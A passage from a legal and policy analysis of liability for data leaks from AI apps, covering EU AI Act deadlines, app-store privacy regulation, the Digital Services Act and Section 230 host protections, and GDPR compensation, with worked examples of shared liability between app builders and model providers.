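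The firm and the shop must both take measures to support AI literacy among their staff, although the amended Act doesn't require them to guarantee any particular level. A training session could teach employees not to paste customers' bank details into prompts, but these duties otherwise have little to do with privacy.

If the firm left its database open, as Codeway did, strangers could read thousands of customers' conversations even though the firm had met all of these duties. The customers would then have to rely on data protection law.

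### A recruitment screener

Now suppose the firm sells a private employer in Lyon an app that ranks job applicants by their CVs. Recruitment is on the Annex III list. The Act makes an exception for systems that pose no significant risk and do only limited work, such as a narrow procedural task, but the exception doesn't cover systems that profile people. The ranking app almost certainly doesn't qualify, though an app that only converted CVs to a standard layout might.

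From 2 December 2027, the firm will have to manage the app's risks, make sure it logs events, and monitor it after sale. Article 15 will also require the firm to protect the app against attacks, including attacks on confidentiality. This is the Act's most direct protection against leaks, and it would require the firm to address prompt injection if the app reads CVs written by strangers.

The employer will have to follow the firm's instructions, assign a competent person to oversee the app and tell applicants that it is using the app. Where data protection law requires an impact assessment, the employer must use the firm's information to carry it out. It must also keep the logs under its control for at least six months, unless other law, especially data protection law, provides otherwise. An investigator could use those logs to find out what happened, but a thief could also steal them. The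 firm could reduce that risk by logging when the app ranked a CV without copying the CV into the log.

A leak may also count as a "serious incident", because the definition includes a malfunction that leads to a breach of EU rules protecting fundamental rights, and data protection is one of those rights. If the app showed one applicant's medical history to another, the employer would probably have to inform the firm immediately and then the authority that supervises AI products. The employer might also have to report a personal data breach to the data protection regulator. A stolen backup would be harder to describe as a malfunction of the AI system.

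These duties won't apply to some screeners for years. If the firm puts the app on the market before 2 December 2027, the high-risk rules will apply only if the app's design changes significantly on or after that date. The firm could keep selling the same version to new customers without triggering those rules. Switching to a different model might well be a significant change, but the amended Act doesn't mention that case. Older systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.

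| Date | Model provider | Shop's assistant | Recruitment screener |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | No separate model duty | Firm and shop: AI literacy, in softer form since July 2026 | Firm and employer: the same |
| 2 August 2025 | Documentation for builders of systems on new models; extra security if the model has systemic risk | No new duty | No new duty |
| 2 August 2026 | Commission can impose fines | Firm: tell customers they are dealing with AI; mark text from new systems | Firm: the same, if the app chats with applicants or generates text |
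| 2 December 2026 | No new duty | Firm: mark text from systems already on the market before August | Firm: the same, if the app generates text |
| 2 August 2027 | Duties extend to models from before August 2025 | No new duty | No new duty |
| 2 December 2027 | Written agreement with the screener's provider | No new duty | Firm: high-risk requirements; employer: oversight, logs and notices |
| 2 August 2028 | Written agreements for AI in Annex I products | No new duty | No new duty |
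| 2 August 2030 | No new duty | No new duty | Deadline for older systems intended for public authorities |

### What the Act leaves to other laws

Compliance with the AI Act is no defence to a data protection claim. Article 2(7) leaves the GDPR intact, apart from limited special rules, such as one that lets companies use sensitive data to detect bias. The software firm must therefore secure applicants' CVs now, even though the high-risk rules don't apply until December 2027.

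The Act also doesn't give injured people a right to claim damages. If the leak of an applicant's CV involved a breach of the Act, the applicant could complain to a national authority, or to the EU's AI Office if the same company made both the model and the app. Either could impose a fine, but the applicant wouldn't receive the money. Compensation depends on other laws, including product liability law.

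The documentation could still help the applicant prove fault. If OpenAI warned in its documentation that the model may follow instructions hidden in files, but the firm let the app read CVs and send emails without human approval, a court could find that the firm ignored a known danger. If OpenAI knew of the weakness but didn't document it, the firm could use that omission to argue that OpenAI should share the blame. Written agreements and logs could also show who had promised to fix the problem and when they learned of it.

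But the applicant has no automatic right to see any of this. Model documentation goes to builders and, on request, to authorities, which must keep confidential information secret. The applicant would probably need a court to order its disclosure. Documentation is also much less useful for the most common leaks. A complete description of the models in Chat & Ask AI would not have shown who left Codeway's database open. That would take the database's access rules and logs, which the AI Act doesn't require anyone to keep for an ordinary app.

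## What mobile app stores were made to do, and when a platform answers for the apps it hosts

The AI Act places few duties on a company that only lists someone else's ordinary app. But many people find AI apps through Apple's, Google's or OpenAI's listings, and some assume that someone has checked them. Regulators have argued since at least 2012 about what mobile app stores owe their users. The results suggest what regulators may demand of a chat service that hosts apps, although a chat service handles far more of its users' data than an app store does.

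### California's optional box

In early 2012, 22 of the 30 most downloaded apps had no privacy policy, according to ZwillGen's *Leading Mobile App Platforms Sign Privacy Agreement with California AG* (2012). Kamala Harris, then California's Attorney General, believed state law already required apps to post a policy if they collected Californians' personal data. More than 50,000 developers had apps in the stores, too many to contact one by one, so Harris went to the companies that ran the stores.

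In 2012, six app store companies signed the California Attorney General's *Joint Statement of Principles*. They were Amazon, Apple, Google, Hewlett-Packard, Microsoft and Research In Motion, the maker of the BlackBerry. They agreed to add a box to their app submission forms where developers could enter a privacy policy or a link to one, which users could read from the store. They also agreed to let users report apps that broke the law or the store's terms, and to have a process for responding. Legal Newsline's *Facebook joins privacy agreement with Calif. AG* reports that Facebook became the seventh company to sign, which extended the agreement to apps inside a social network.

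The stores didn't have to read the policies or check that apps followed them. The box was optional for developers, and the agreement wasn't legally binding. But the approach lasted, and Apple now requires a privacy policy from every app.

### Path and the address book

In 2013 the social network Path settled FTC charges that its iPhone app had collected users' entire address books, even when they had not chosen to search their contacts for friends. The app took names, phone numbers, home addresses and dates of birth, many of which presumably belonged to people who had never used Path. Path agreed to independent privacy assessments every other year for 20 years. It also paid $800,000 over a separate charge that it had collected data from about 3,000 children without their parents' consent.

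The settlement required nothing of Apple, whose software had let the app read the address book without asking the user. Apple had already changed this in 2012, when it began requiring apps to get the user's permission before reading contacts.

At about the same time, FTC staff published *Mobile Privacy Disclosures* (2013), which advises app stores and the companies that make phone operating systems. It describes these companies as gatekeepers with more power than anyone else to improve apps' privacy disclosures. It recommends that they ask for consent just before an app reads someone's location, and consider doing the same for contacts and photos. It also recommends that they tell users how much they check apps, and that they enforce their own rules on privacy policies, because a contract that nobody enforces is only "a paper exercise".

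FTC staff also recognised that a phone's maker knows what an app takes from the phone, but not necessarily what users type into the app or what the app passes on. Most of the data at risk in AI apps is of these two kinds. Someone who types a diagnosis into Chat & Ask AI, for example, sees no permission prompt, because the app isn't requesting data from the phone.

The advice was voluntary, and the staff admitted they had no information on what it would cost. The FTC had also just decided not to apply its children's privacy rules to stores that only give access to other companies' apps.

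### Facebook and Cambridge Analytica

Facebook was more closely involved with the apps on its platform than any mobile store because it gave them users' data. When someone used an app, Facebook could also send the developer information about that person's friends. One developer, Aleksandr Kogan, used a personality quiz to gather data for Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy. About 270,000 people installed the quiz, but Facebook estimated that up to 87 million people's data may have been shared.

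The FTC (2019) alleged that Facebook generally didn't screen developers or their apps before giving them users' data, and only required developers to accept its terms. Facebook claimed to punish violations it learned of later, but by then the developer had the data. According to the FTC, Facebook also enforced its rules inconsistently, often depending on whether it profited from the developer. In 2014, Facebook announced that it would stop giving developers data about users' friends, but it allegedly kept sharing some until at least June 2018.

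Facebook paid a $5 billion penalty and accepted a 20-year order. The order requires it to remove developers who don't certify that they follow its rules or can't justify their need for particular data, and to report to the FTC within 30 days of discovering an incident that compromised the data of 500 or more users. The FTC took separate action against Kogan and Cambridge Analytica, but the developer's misconduct didn't excuse the platform.

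The case is a weaker precedent than the size of the penalty makes it seem. The FTC could seek a penalty because Facebook was already under a 2012 order that barred it from misleading users about privacy. The charges also covered facial recognition and the use of security phone numbers for advertising. Because Facebook settled, no court decided whether a platform breaks the law merely by failing to screen developers. A platform that had made no promises to its users would have a better defence.

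### Whether privacy labels told the truth

Apple began requiring privacy labels in 2020 and Google in 2022, according to *Unpacking Privacy Labels* (2023). A label on an app's store page briefly summarizes what data the app collects and why. The developer fills it in, so the store mostly relies on the developer to be accurate.

*Data Safety vs. App Privacy* (2023) summarises several tests of these labels. One team compared the labels of 5,102 iPhone apps with what the apps did and found that 67% were inconsistent. Most of the apps didn't disclose some of the data they collected or what they used it for. Another team studied 1,759 iPhone apps before and after Apple introduced the labels, and concluded that the labels hadn't changed how the apps used data. On Android, the Mozilla Foundation compared the labels of 40 leading apps with their privacy policies and found that almost 80% didn't match.

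The Mozilla figure is the weakest of these, because the sample was small and a company's policy may describe data that a given app doesn't collect. The 67% figure is better evidence because the researchers examined the apps themselves.

*The Overview of Privacy Labels and their Compatibility with Privacy Policies* (2023) compared about 100,000 apps that had privacy labels in both stores. For 22% of them, the developer had declared in one store that the app collected data and in the other that it didn't. The developer of KineMaster, a video editor with more than 400 million downloads on Google Play, declared no data collection there but told Apple's users that the app collected their location. Some apps may work differently on the two kinds of phone, but it seems unlikely that all 22,000 do.

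Many of these errors may be honest. *Disclosure Divergence* (2026) cites interviews in which developers misunderstood the terms on Apple's form or weren't sure what to declare, and evidence that some declare more than they collect. But developers have a reason to declare too little, since research cited in *Honesty is the Best Policy* (2023) found that labels disclosing sensitive data reduce demand for an app.

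Even an accurate label wouldn't reveal an open database like Codeway's. App review would have to check for that fault, and these studies didn't test app review. The leaking apps found in Apple's store aren't enough to calculate its reviewers' error rate, because nobody knows how many leaky apps they rejected.

### The French division of duties

France's data protection regulator, the CNIL, set out duties for everyone involved in an app. CNIL's *Recommendation on mobile applications* (2025), first adopted in July 2024, distinguishes five roles:

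- the publisher, which offers the app to users;
- the developer, which writes the code;
- suppliers of ready-made software components, known as SDKs;
- the company that provides the phone's operating system;
- the app store.

One company can have several roles. If the software firm released its drafting tool as a phone app, it would be both publisher and developer. OpenAI would resemble a component supplier, because some of the components the CNIL describes also send app data to an outside service. Companies that run an app directory inside a chat service could adapt much of the advice, although chat services aren't among the CNIL's examples of similar environments, which include cars, smart speakers and the games service Steam.

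The CNIL's draft recommended that stores analyse the apps publishers submit, check them against basic data protection rules and help users exercise their rights (Autorité de la concurrence, *As the CNIL publishes the final version of its recommendations*). The Autorité, the French competition regulator, objected that existing law didn't require stores to play such a large part. The CNIL then separated legal duties from good practice more clearly in the final version. In *Mobile applications* (2025), the CNIL also announced a campaign of investigations into mobile apps from spring 2025.

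According to the CNIL, setting rules for reviewing apps doesn't in itself involve personal data. A store therefore wouldn't become a controller of an app's chats just by approving the app. The publisher would still be responsible for those chats, even if the store's reviewers had been careless.

### Apple's rule on other companies' AI

In November 2025 Apple amended its privacy rules to mention AI. The *App Review Guidelines* (2025) require an app to clearly disclose where it will share personal data with third parties, "including with third-party AI", and to get explicit permission first. Apple can remove an app that breaks the rule and expel its developer. Digital Watch's *New guidelines by Apple curb how apps send user data* presents the change as giving users more control as AI features spread. Google added a similar rule for Android in July 2026, according to *Apple App Store AI Data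 Sharing Guidelines*, a blog post by the software testing company QAwerk.

Apple has enforced the rule in at least some cases. In *iOS App Review*, a thread on Apple's developer forum, a developer complains that Apple repeatedly rejected their app. Apple said the app didn't explain what data it sent to an AI service, name the recipient or ask permission.

But Apple's reviewers see the app from the user's side, so they can see a wrapper app send messages to the builder's server but not what the server passes on to a model. Apple often depends on the builder to disclose that. The rule also works poorly for people who aren't using the app. Unless the law allows otherwise, it requires permission from the person whose data the app shares, but the letting agency's employee can press "agree" without anyone asking the tenant.

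Another of Apple's rules covers apps that offer smaller programs inside them, including chatbots and plug-ins. The developer of the main app is responsible for that software, must make sure it complies with Apple's rules and the law, and may not share data with any of it unless the user explicitly consents each time. On its face, this rule could cover third-party plug-ins in ChatGPT's iPhone app. OpenAI would then be responsible to Apple for those plug-ins, even though it disclaims responsibility to users for their risks. Users couldn't enforce Apple's rule, though, because it is part of a contract between Apple and OpenAI.

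### The EU's exemption for hosts

App stores can change their rules at any time. In the EU, a platform's legal position depends largely on the Digital Services Act (DSA), which has applied in full since February 2024. Under Article 6, a company that stores information for its users isn't liable for illegal content it doesn't know about, provided it acts quickly once it finds out. If someone claims damages, the company can also lose this protection if it knew facts that made the illegality obvious.

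Suppose a researcher sends Apple proof that anyone can open the drafting app's database, and Apple keeps offering the app for two months. The DSA's definition of illegal content includes information connected with an unlawful service, so a court might decide that Apple had lost its exemption. Even then, Apple would be liable only if the tenants showed that it had broken some other law.

EU countries can't require a host to monitor everything it stores. But under Article 7 of the Digital Services Act, a host that voluntarily looks for illegal content in good faith doesn't lose its protection from liability for that reason alone. Apple therefore can't argue that scanning for leaking apps would automatically make it liable for the ones it missed.

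The exemption also requires a host to stay fairly neutral. In *L'Oréal v eBay* (2011), under an older version of the rule, the EU Court of Justice held that a marketplace could lose the exemption by taking an active role, for instance by helping sellers promote their offers. OpenAI hosts a builder's knowledge file, but it also runs the model that reads the file and writes the answer. It would be hard to argue that OpenAI merely stored that answer for somebody else.

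Marketplaces where consumers buy from traders must also collect traders' names and contact details, try to verify them and show them to buyers. If a marketplace learns that a trader sold something illegal, it must warn recent buyers whose contact details it has. A leaking app might count as an illegal service, but the duty to warn covers people who "purchased" it, so users of a free app might not be warned.

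From 1 March 2027, Google Play will publish the phone number and address of developers who earn money from apps in Europe, InternetUA's *Google змусить розробників Android оприлюднювати домашні адреси* (2026) reports. This would help people identify the developer they want to sue. It could also reveal solo developers' home addresses to users worldwide. Apple plans to show addresses only in the European countries that require it, and accepts post office boxes.

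In August 2026 the European Commission designated ChatGPT a very large online search engine, according to *Global Digital Policy Roundup* (Buza and Vaithyanathan, 2026). Companies have four months after designation to comply with extra duties, including assessing and reducing serious risks to fundamental rights such as data protection. Designating ChatGPT as a search engine doesn't settle whether its app directory is a marketplace.

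### A marketplace as controller

In December 2025 the EU Court of Justice took away much of the protection that platforms had expected in data protection cases. The case began when an unknown person posted an advert on a Romanian website run by Russmedia, falsely presenting a woman as offering sexual services and giving her photos and phone number. Russmedia removed it within an hour of her request, but other sites had already copied it, according to the IDPC, Malta's data protection regulator.

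The CJEU (2025) held that Russmedia was a controller of the personal data in the advert, because the advert reached the public only through its marketplace. Removing the advert within an hour was therefore not enough, though it might have been under the host exemption. Before publishing adverts, a marketplace must identify those that contain sensitive data, such as details of someone's sex life or health. It must check that the advertiser is the person described or has that person's explicit consent, and refuse the advert if not. It must also try to stop other sites from copying adverts with such data.

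Russmedia couldn't use the host exemption to avoid these duties. Mondaq's *Toward a Two Tier Liability Regime for Online Platforms* explains that the law containing the exemption excluded data protection. A platform may therefore be exempt from liability for a defamatory advert but still be responsible for the personal data in it.

How far this applies to AI apps depends on who made the data public. Suppose a clinic's receptionist makes a public GPT and uploads a list of patients and their diagnoses. Strangers can get the list only because OpenAI hosts the GPT, much as they could see the advert only because Russmedia published it. A court could decide that OpenAI should have checked the file for health data before making it available to the public through the GPT. OpenAI would reply that Russmedia published adverts for everyone to read, while a GPT reveals a file only when someone asks the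 right question. That argument is weaker if, as researchers found in 2024, the platform sends file contents to any user's browser.

Shared chats are closer to the advert, because users publish them as web pages through the platform. A user who shares a conversation about a friend's illness is publishing someone else's health data, and a "share" button doesn't check for that.

The ruling is much less useful against Apple for a leak like Codeway's. Apple published the app's store page, which contained no chats. The leaked chats came from Codeway's database, which Apple didn't run. In the letting example, the check before publication wouldn't apply to rent arrears on any platform, because they aren't legally "sensitive data".

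The Court left a practical problem, because it is hard to see how a large marketplace can find the sensitive adverts without examining all of them, and EU countries may not order it to monitor everything. The EDPB's *Guidelines 3/2025 on the interplay between the DSA and the GDPR* (2026), adopted in final form in September, address part of this problem in a section on marketplaces' duties for adverts that contain personal data. The two laws have equal rank, so a platform can't use compliance with one as an excuse for ignoring the other. The regulators for each law should consult one another when a case involves both.

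The EDPB also confirmed that a platform may have a legitimate interest in voluntarily searching for illegal content, which could give it a legal ground for handling personal data during the search. It added a paragraph on this after a consultation that drew 33 responses, 18 of them from companies and business associations, according to its consultation report. A host would need such a ground to scan public knowledge files for patient lists.

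UK courts don't have to follow *Russmedia*, and the DSA doesn't apply in the UK, which kept the older host exemption. Under the UK government's voluntary code of practice, published in 2022, app stores should run security checks on apps.

### How far US immunity reaches

US law protects hosts more strongly than EU law does. Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996 prevents courts from treating an online service as the publisher of information that someone else provided. Unlike the EU exemption, it can apply even if the service knew about the problem. In 2022 a federal court in California relied on it to dismiss a claim that Google should have removed the messaging app Telegram from its store. A user of Chat & Ask AI who sued Apple for listing the app would probably face the same defence.

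The immunity doesn't cover information that the service helped create. Appeals courts have also allowed some claims over a service's own promises, as in *Barnes v. Yahoo* (2009), and over the design of its product, as in *Lemmon v. Snap* (2021). The FTC's case against Facebook was about Facebook's own promises and transfers of data, so the fact that outside developers built the apps was no defense.

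On that reasoning, OpenAI would struggle to use Section 230 as a defense if its access check let a stranger open a builder's private file. The builder supplied the file, but the claim would be about OpenAI's security. If the model instead repeats part of the file in an answer, the case is harder to classify, because the builder supplied the facts and OpenAI's model wrote the sentence.

### Comparing a chat service with a mobile store

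A mobile app store distributes code. Once the app is on the phone, it exchanges messages with the builder's server, and the store rarely has access to them. A chat service, by contrast, runs the assistant, keeps the conversation and controls which parts go to an outside app.

| | Mobile app store | Facebook's platform in 2014 | Chat service with apps |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the developer gets from the platform | Distribution to users' phones | Data about users and their friends | Parts of users' conversations |
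| What the platform can check beforehand | App's code, permissions and behaviour in a demo | Developer's reasons for wanting data | Description of each tool and the data it requests |
| What the platform can see during use | Very little | Each transfer of data to the developer | Conversation and each request it sends |
| What it can't see | Builder's database | What the developer did with the data | Builder's database |
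| What it can do after a leak | Remove the app and tell people who downloaded it | Stop further transfers | Stop further transfers and identify whose messages it sent |

The Facebook case is the closest precedent for apps inside ChatGPT because in both, the platform collects the data first and then gives some of it to a developer. FTC staff had already argued in 2013 that platforms that pass user information to developers should use contracts to control what the developers do with it. The tenant whose arrears end up in a prompt is in much the same position as the Facebook friend who never installed Kogan's quiz.

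OpenAI now checks identities and reviews tools, which is more than Facebook allegedly did. But it failed to keep actions that collect passwords out of GPTs, which is closer to what the FTC alleged against Facebook. US regulators would probably still need a broken promise or an unfair practice to bring a case.

Permission prompts could also work better in a chat service than they did on phones. A phone can let users choose whether an app may read their contacts, but it usually can't show what the app will do with that data. A chat service could show the exact text it is about to send, with the tenant's name in it, and let the employee remove the name. If prompts appeared every time, users would soon stop reading them, so it would make sense to show them only for messages that seem to contain names, health details or financial information.

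The case for labels that developers fill in themselves is weaker for OpenAI than it was for Apple and Google, which couldn't see much of what apps collected. OpenAI can see what it sends to each app, so it could produce the label from its own records. Users could then compare what an app had received with what its developer had declared. An optional link to a privacy policy would suit OpenAI even less than labels written by developers.

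Once data reaches the app builder's server, a chat service is in nearly the same position as a mobile app store. If strangers copy conversations from a database that OpenAI doesn't run, having carried the original chat doesn't mean OpenAI could have prevented the theft. But OpenAI could have limited what it sent to the builder, and its records could help identify the people affected, whereas Apple could tell Codeway's users only that they had once downloaded the app.

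The app-store comparison is misleading for a hosted assistant with no outside server. Everything stays on OpenAI's systems, so for security purposes OpenAI is in the position of a company that operates an app, as Codeway does, rather than one that only lists apps. The comparison still works for wrapper apps in Apple's or Google's store, including those that use OpenAI's models.

### Scale, cost and the power of gatekeepers

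Platforms reply that they host too many apps to inspect each one. By early 2013, Apple's store already had more than 800,000 apps and Google's had 700,000, so no team of reviewers could study every builder's database rules.

Software can do some of the checking, such as looking for open databases and for tools that request passwords. Testing a builder's database without permission might break computer misuse laws, but a store could require builders to agree to such tests before it lists their apps. Automated checks won't show whether an app needs someone's medical history, because that takes judgement.

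Cost is harder to assess. The FTC had no figures in 2013, though it noted that Apple and Google kept 30% of the price of each app they sold. An automated test for public databases would probably cost little by comparison. Builders also bear some of the cost, as the developer with the repeated rejections found. A false alarm that keeps an app out of a store for two weeks may seriously hurt a firm with one product, even if it barely affects Apple.

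The objection about power is stronger. Apple, Google and OpenAI all offer products that compete with apps they host, so a duty to police apps can become a reason to obstruct rivals. *Apple is forced to stop favoring its own apps* (Chen, 2026) reports that in August 2026 Germany's competition authority found that Apple's prompts about data collection favoured its own apps over other companies'. France's Autorité de la concurrence worried that stores could learn useful business information from the apps they reviewed, and that the CNIL was in effect handing its job as regulator to Apple and Google.

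A July 2026 decision requires Google to give rival AI assistants access to Android features that its own assistant can use. In *Europe Can Open Phones to Rival AI Without Closing the Door*, Bologa (2026) accepts that large platforms have a commercial interest in portraying openness as dangerous, but argues that regulators should test each security objection, be prepared to find that it is right, and check whether the platform applies the same safeguard to its own assistant.

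More competition among stores won't remove the problem. *Challengers Approach* (Liu and Gedlu, 2026) reports that Google has begun to let rival app stores reach users through Google Play. Some Android users may therefore soon rely on checks by a company they know less well. Apple still applies its privacy rules, including the one on third-party AI, to iPhone apps that rival stores distribute in the EU. That protects users of those stores, but it also lets Apple keep some control over its competitors' products.

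The Autorité proposed that stores apply the same checks to their own apps as to other apps, give developers a way to dispute decisions, and leave any privacy scores to a regulator or an independent body. It also wanted the CNIL to make clear that stores needn't verify what developers declare. This proposal would limit the stores' power, but it would leave in place the main weakness that the label studies found.

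A narrow technical test would avoid most of this conflict. If the rule is that strangers must not be able to open a user's chats, the store can publish the test and has little discretion over the result. A builder whose app fails can fix the database, repeat the test, and show the result to a regulator if the store still refuses the app. The store could also run the test on its own chat app and publish the result.

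## Compensating the people whose data leaked

People whose data leaked need their own legal claims to get compensation. Apple can remove a leaking app from its store, and a regulator can fine the builder, but neither step pays them. For personal data, the main claim in the EU and the UK is under Article 82 of the GDPR.

### Whom the victims can sue

Anyone who suffers damage because a company broke the GDPR can claim compensation from the controller or the processor. The damage may be material, such as money lost to a fraudster, or non-material, such as distress.

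Any controller involved in processing that broke the GDPR is liable for the damage it caused. A processor is liable only if it broke a duty that the GDPR places specifically on processors, or acted outside or against the controller's lawful instructions. Security is one of those duties, so a software firm that leaves its database open is liable to the letting agency's tenants. The duty of data protection by design falls on controllers, so if the app collected more details than a letter needs, the tenants would normally have to sue the agency.

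The same rule covers a model provider that acts as a processor. If OpenAI kept prompts that it had agreed to delete, and a thief then stole them, the tenants could argue that OpenAI had acted against instructions. If a court found that OpenAI was a joint controller, the tenants could rely on the wider liability that controllers face. This is one reason companies argue so hard about their roles.

A company has a defence if it can show that it was "not in any way responsible" for what caused the damage. In *Natsionalna agentsia za prihodite* (2023), the case about the hacked Bulgarian tax agency, the Court of Justice of the EU read this defence narrowly, noting that lawmakers had deliberately added the words "in any way". A controller can't rely on the defence just because a criminal stole the data, if its own poor security made the theft possible. It can do so if it proves that its failure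 did not cause the damage. For example, if the letting agency never trained its staff in security, but the thief took the data from the software firm's open database, training would not have prevented the theft.

The agency would still struggle to avoid liability by blaming the firm, because it chose the firm and the GDPR doesn't treat a processor as a third party. In a 2024 case about the music service Deezer, an appeals court in Dresden held that a controller had to check that its former supplier had deleted customers' data. The agency would likewise need to show that it had checked the firm's work.

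### When distress and fear count as damage

A violation alone doesn't entitle anyone to money. The Court settled this in a case against the Austrian postal service, which had used an algorithm to guess people's political leanings. One man learned that the algorithm had linked him to a political party. The postal service hadn't shared the guess with anyone, but he said it left him feeling upset and exposed, and he asked for €1,000.

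*Mere infringement of the GDPR does not give rise to a right* (2023), a press release from the Court of Justice of the EU, lists three conditions for compensation: a violation of the GDPR, damage, and a causal link between them. But the Court also ruled that the damage needn't be serious, so national courts can't reject a claim just because the distress was minor.

The Bulgarian case went further, because the claimant's damage was fear of future harm. Hackers had put the data of more than 6 million people online, and several hundred of them sued. This claimant wanted about €510 because she feared that someone might misuse her data, or even blackmail, assault or kidnap her. According to its press release *Cybercrime* (2023), the Court accepted that fear of misuse can itself be damage. She could claim before anyone misused her data, but the national court had to check that her fear was well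 founded in her circumstances.

A 2024 case against the German electronics chain MediaMarktSaturn shows when that check can defeat a claim. An employee mistakenly gave one customer's paperwork to another, and staff got it back within half an hour. The Court held that a purely hypothetical risk isn't enough for compensation when nobody had read the data. By the same reasoning, a user whose chats sat in an open database would have a weak claim if complete access logs showed that no stranger had opened them. If the logs were missing, the builder would find it much harder to show this.

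Milder feelings can also count. *Job application data breach*, from heise online, describes a bank employee who sent a message about an applicant's salary negotiations to someone the applicant knew. The Court held in 2025 that the negative feelings this caused could justify compensation without any financial loss. A tenant whose arrears were disclosed to a neighbour would have a similar argument.

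However, claimants must have actually suffered the damage and must not have been its main cause. In *Brillen Rottler GmbH & Co. KG v TC* (2026), an optician accused a newsletter subscriber of asking companies for his data only so that he could demand compensation when they refused. The Court ruled that people can claim for losing control of their data, but not if they handed it over to create a claim. Someone who knew an app was leaking and typed in a diagnosis just to claim compensation would probably not receive any.

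Article 82 of the UK version of the GDPR, *Regulation (EU) 2016/679* (2016), opens with the same words as the EU version. In 2025 the Court of Appeal of England and Wales let police officers continue their claims over pension statements that had been sent to old addresses. It held that UK law, like EU law, sets no minimum level of seriousness for the harm, and that a well-founded fear of misuse can count.

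### Who has to prove that security was adequate

The first Bulgarian court dismissed the claim partly because the claimant hadn't shown what the tax agency did wrong, which was close to impossible for someone who had never seen its systems. The Court of Justice put the burden of proof on the controller, reasoning that the right to compensation would otherwise lose much of its effect.

The national court then has to judge the security in two steps. First, it identifies the risks of a breach and how much harm a breach could do to people. Then it decides whether the controller's measures suited those risks, given the available technology and its cost. It must look at how the measures worked in practice as well as what the controller intended. An expert's report can help, but the court can't require one in every case or treat it as conclusive.

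A hosting company that lost prompts through a previously unknown software flaw would have a better chance of passing this test than a builder that left its database open. The host could show when the flaw became public, when it installed the fix and what other safeguards protected the prompts.

It is less clear how far the ruling helps someone who sues only a processor. The Court relied partly on the principle of accountability, which the GDPR imposes on controllers. Under Article 82, a processor that claims it wasn't responsible must still prove it. But a tenant might first have to show that the software firm broke its security duty, so it would be safer to sue the agency as well.

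### What a claim is worth

The GDPR doesn't set compensation amounts, so they depend on national law. Article 82 aims to compensate the person fully, and the EU Court of Justice has ruled that its purpose is not to punish. A reckless builder therefore owes no more than a slightly careless one for the same distress.

Ordinary awards are small. In 2024 Germany's Federal Court of Justice suggested that about €100 might be appropriate for loss of control over data that outsiders had collected from Facebook. JD Supra's *GCEU Awards €50,000 in Non‑Material Damages for Unlawful OLAF Data Disclosure* reports a much larger award, made after an EU body disclosed fraud allegations. The claimant had lost a professorship offer that referred to the allegations and had medical evidence of harm to her health. Her claim fell under separate rules for EU institutions, so it is a poor guide to what an app's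 user would receive.

A company may never pay most of the compensation it theoretically owes. Few people will hire a lawyer to recover €100 or even €500. EU countries must let approved consumer organisations bring cases for groups of people, though the procedure varies. In England, the Supreme Court's judgment in *Lloyd v Google* (2021) made it very difficult to claim for millions of people at once without showing what each had suffered.

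### Eight thousand claims and a builder with €300,000

Suppose a small company runs a debt-advice app for consumers, and strangers copy the chats of 8,000 users. A court awards each user €500, or €4 million in all, but the company has only €300,000.

If the chats leaked from the builder's own open database and the model provider did nothing wrong, only the builder is liable. Each user would get €37.50 if the builder's money were divided equally, and less if the builder had other debts or the insolvency cost anything.

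Now suppose the thief stole the chats from the model provider's storage, using an API key that the builder had left in public code. The provider should have deleted the chats months earlier, as the builder had instructed. The theft required both mistakes, and the court puts 70% of the responsibility on the builder and 30% on the provider.

Under Article 82(4), companies that are involved in the same processing and responsible for the damage are each liable for all of it. The users can therefore claim the full €4 million from the provider, and each of them receives €500. Article 82(5) lets the provider claim back the builder's share of €2.8 million. But the builder has only €300,000, so the provider, which was 30% responsible, bears €3.7 million, or 92.5% of the total.

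A provider could reasonably call it unfair to have to pay when the builder can't, but otherwise the users bear the loss, and they had even less to do with the leak. The provider also chose to sell to this builder and could have asked whether the builder had insurance. The stronger objection is that a provider facing such claims may turn away small builders or charge them more.

A company can claim money back under Article 82(5) only if it has paid full compensation. If the builder paid its €300,000 to the users and closed, it couldn't then demand 30% of that sum from the provider.

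### What a liability cap changes

A liability cap binds only the companies that agreed to it. If the contract capped what the builder owed the provider at €100,000, the provider would still have to pay the users €4 million. It would then recover €100,000 from the builder and bear the remaining €3.9 million.

| | Only builder is liable | Both are liable, no cap | Both are liable, builder's debt to provider capped at €100,000 |
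|---|---|---|---|
| Each user receives | €37.50 | €500 | €500 |
| Provider pays users | Nothing | €4 million | €4 million |
| Provider recovers from builder | Nothing | €300,000 | €100,000 |
| Provider finally bears | Nothing | €3.7 million | €3.9 million |

In practice the cap more often protects the provider. Suppose the builder belongs to a large group and pays the users itself. It could normally claim the provider's 30% share, or €1.2 million, from the provider. But if their contract limits the provider's liability to the past year's fees, say €24,000, the builder may recover only that and bear the remaining €3,976,000. The builder could argue that the cap covers only claims for breach of contract, not its separate right under the GDPR. Whether that argument succeeds would depend on the contract's wording and the law that governs it.

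None of this reduces the users' €500. Unlike the tenants in the letting example, they accepted the builder's terms of service, but EU and UK consumer law lets courts disregard unfair terms. A clause limiting a careless builder's liability for leaked debt records to €10 would be an obvious candidate.

### When software counts as a defective product

From 9 December 2026, some people harmed by software in the EU will have another way to claim compensation. The European Parliament and Council's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024), also known as the Product Liability Directive, treats software as a product even when people use it over the internet. The manufacturer of a defective product is liable even if it was not careless. The claimant has to prove the defect, the damage and the link between them, although courts can presume some of this if the evidence is too technical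 or the company withholds it. The rules cover products that companies place on the market after 9 December 2026, according to the European Parliament's summary.

But a leak doesn't by itself create a claim under the directive, which covers only death or personal injury, damage to property, and the destruction or corruption of data not used for professional purposes. Its introduction states that a privacy violation alone doesn't trigger liability, and that a data leak is different from the destruction of data. If strangers copy a user's chats but leave the originals intact, the user has to rely on the GDPR for compensation.

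Suppose instead that an assistant organises a family's photos, and a planted email causes the model to delete them. The family could claim the cost of recovering the photos, unless it could restore them from a backup for free. The letting agency couldn't claim for a deleted rent ledger, because it used the ledger for work.

A leak could also injure someone. If strangers published a therapy chatbot's conversations and a user developed a medically recognised psychological illness as a result, the user might claim compensation for the illness and its costs. Ordinary worry wouldn't be enough. A security weakness can make software defective, and the manufacturer can't reduce its liability by pointing out that a hacker exploited the weakness.

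The family with the deleted photos could sue the app's builder, and perhaps the model provider too. The directive makes the manufacturer of a defective component liable alongside the product's manufacturer if the component made the product defective. It doesn't name models behind an API, but they seem to fit its definition of a "related service", a digital service that a product needs for one of its functions. Each liable company owes the whole amount, and no contract can limit what the family receives.

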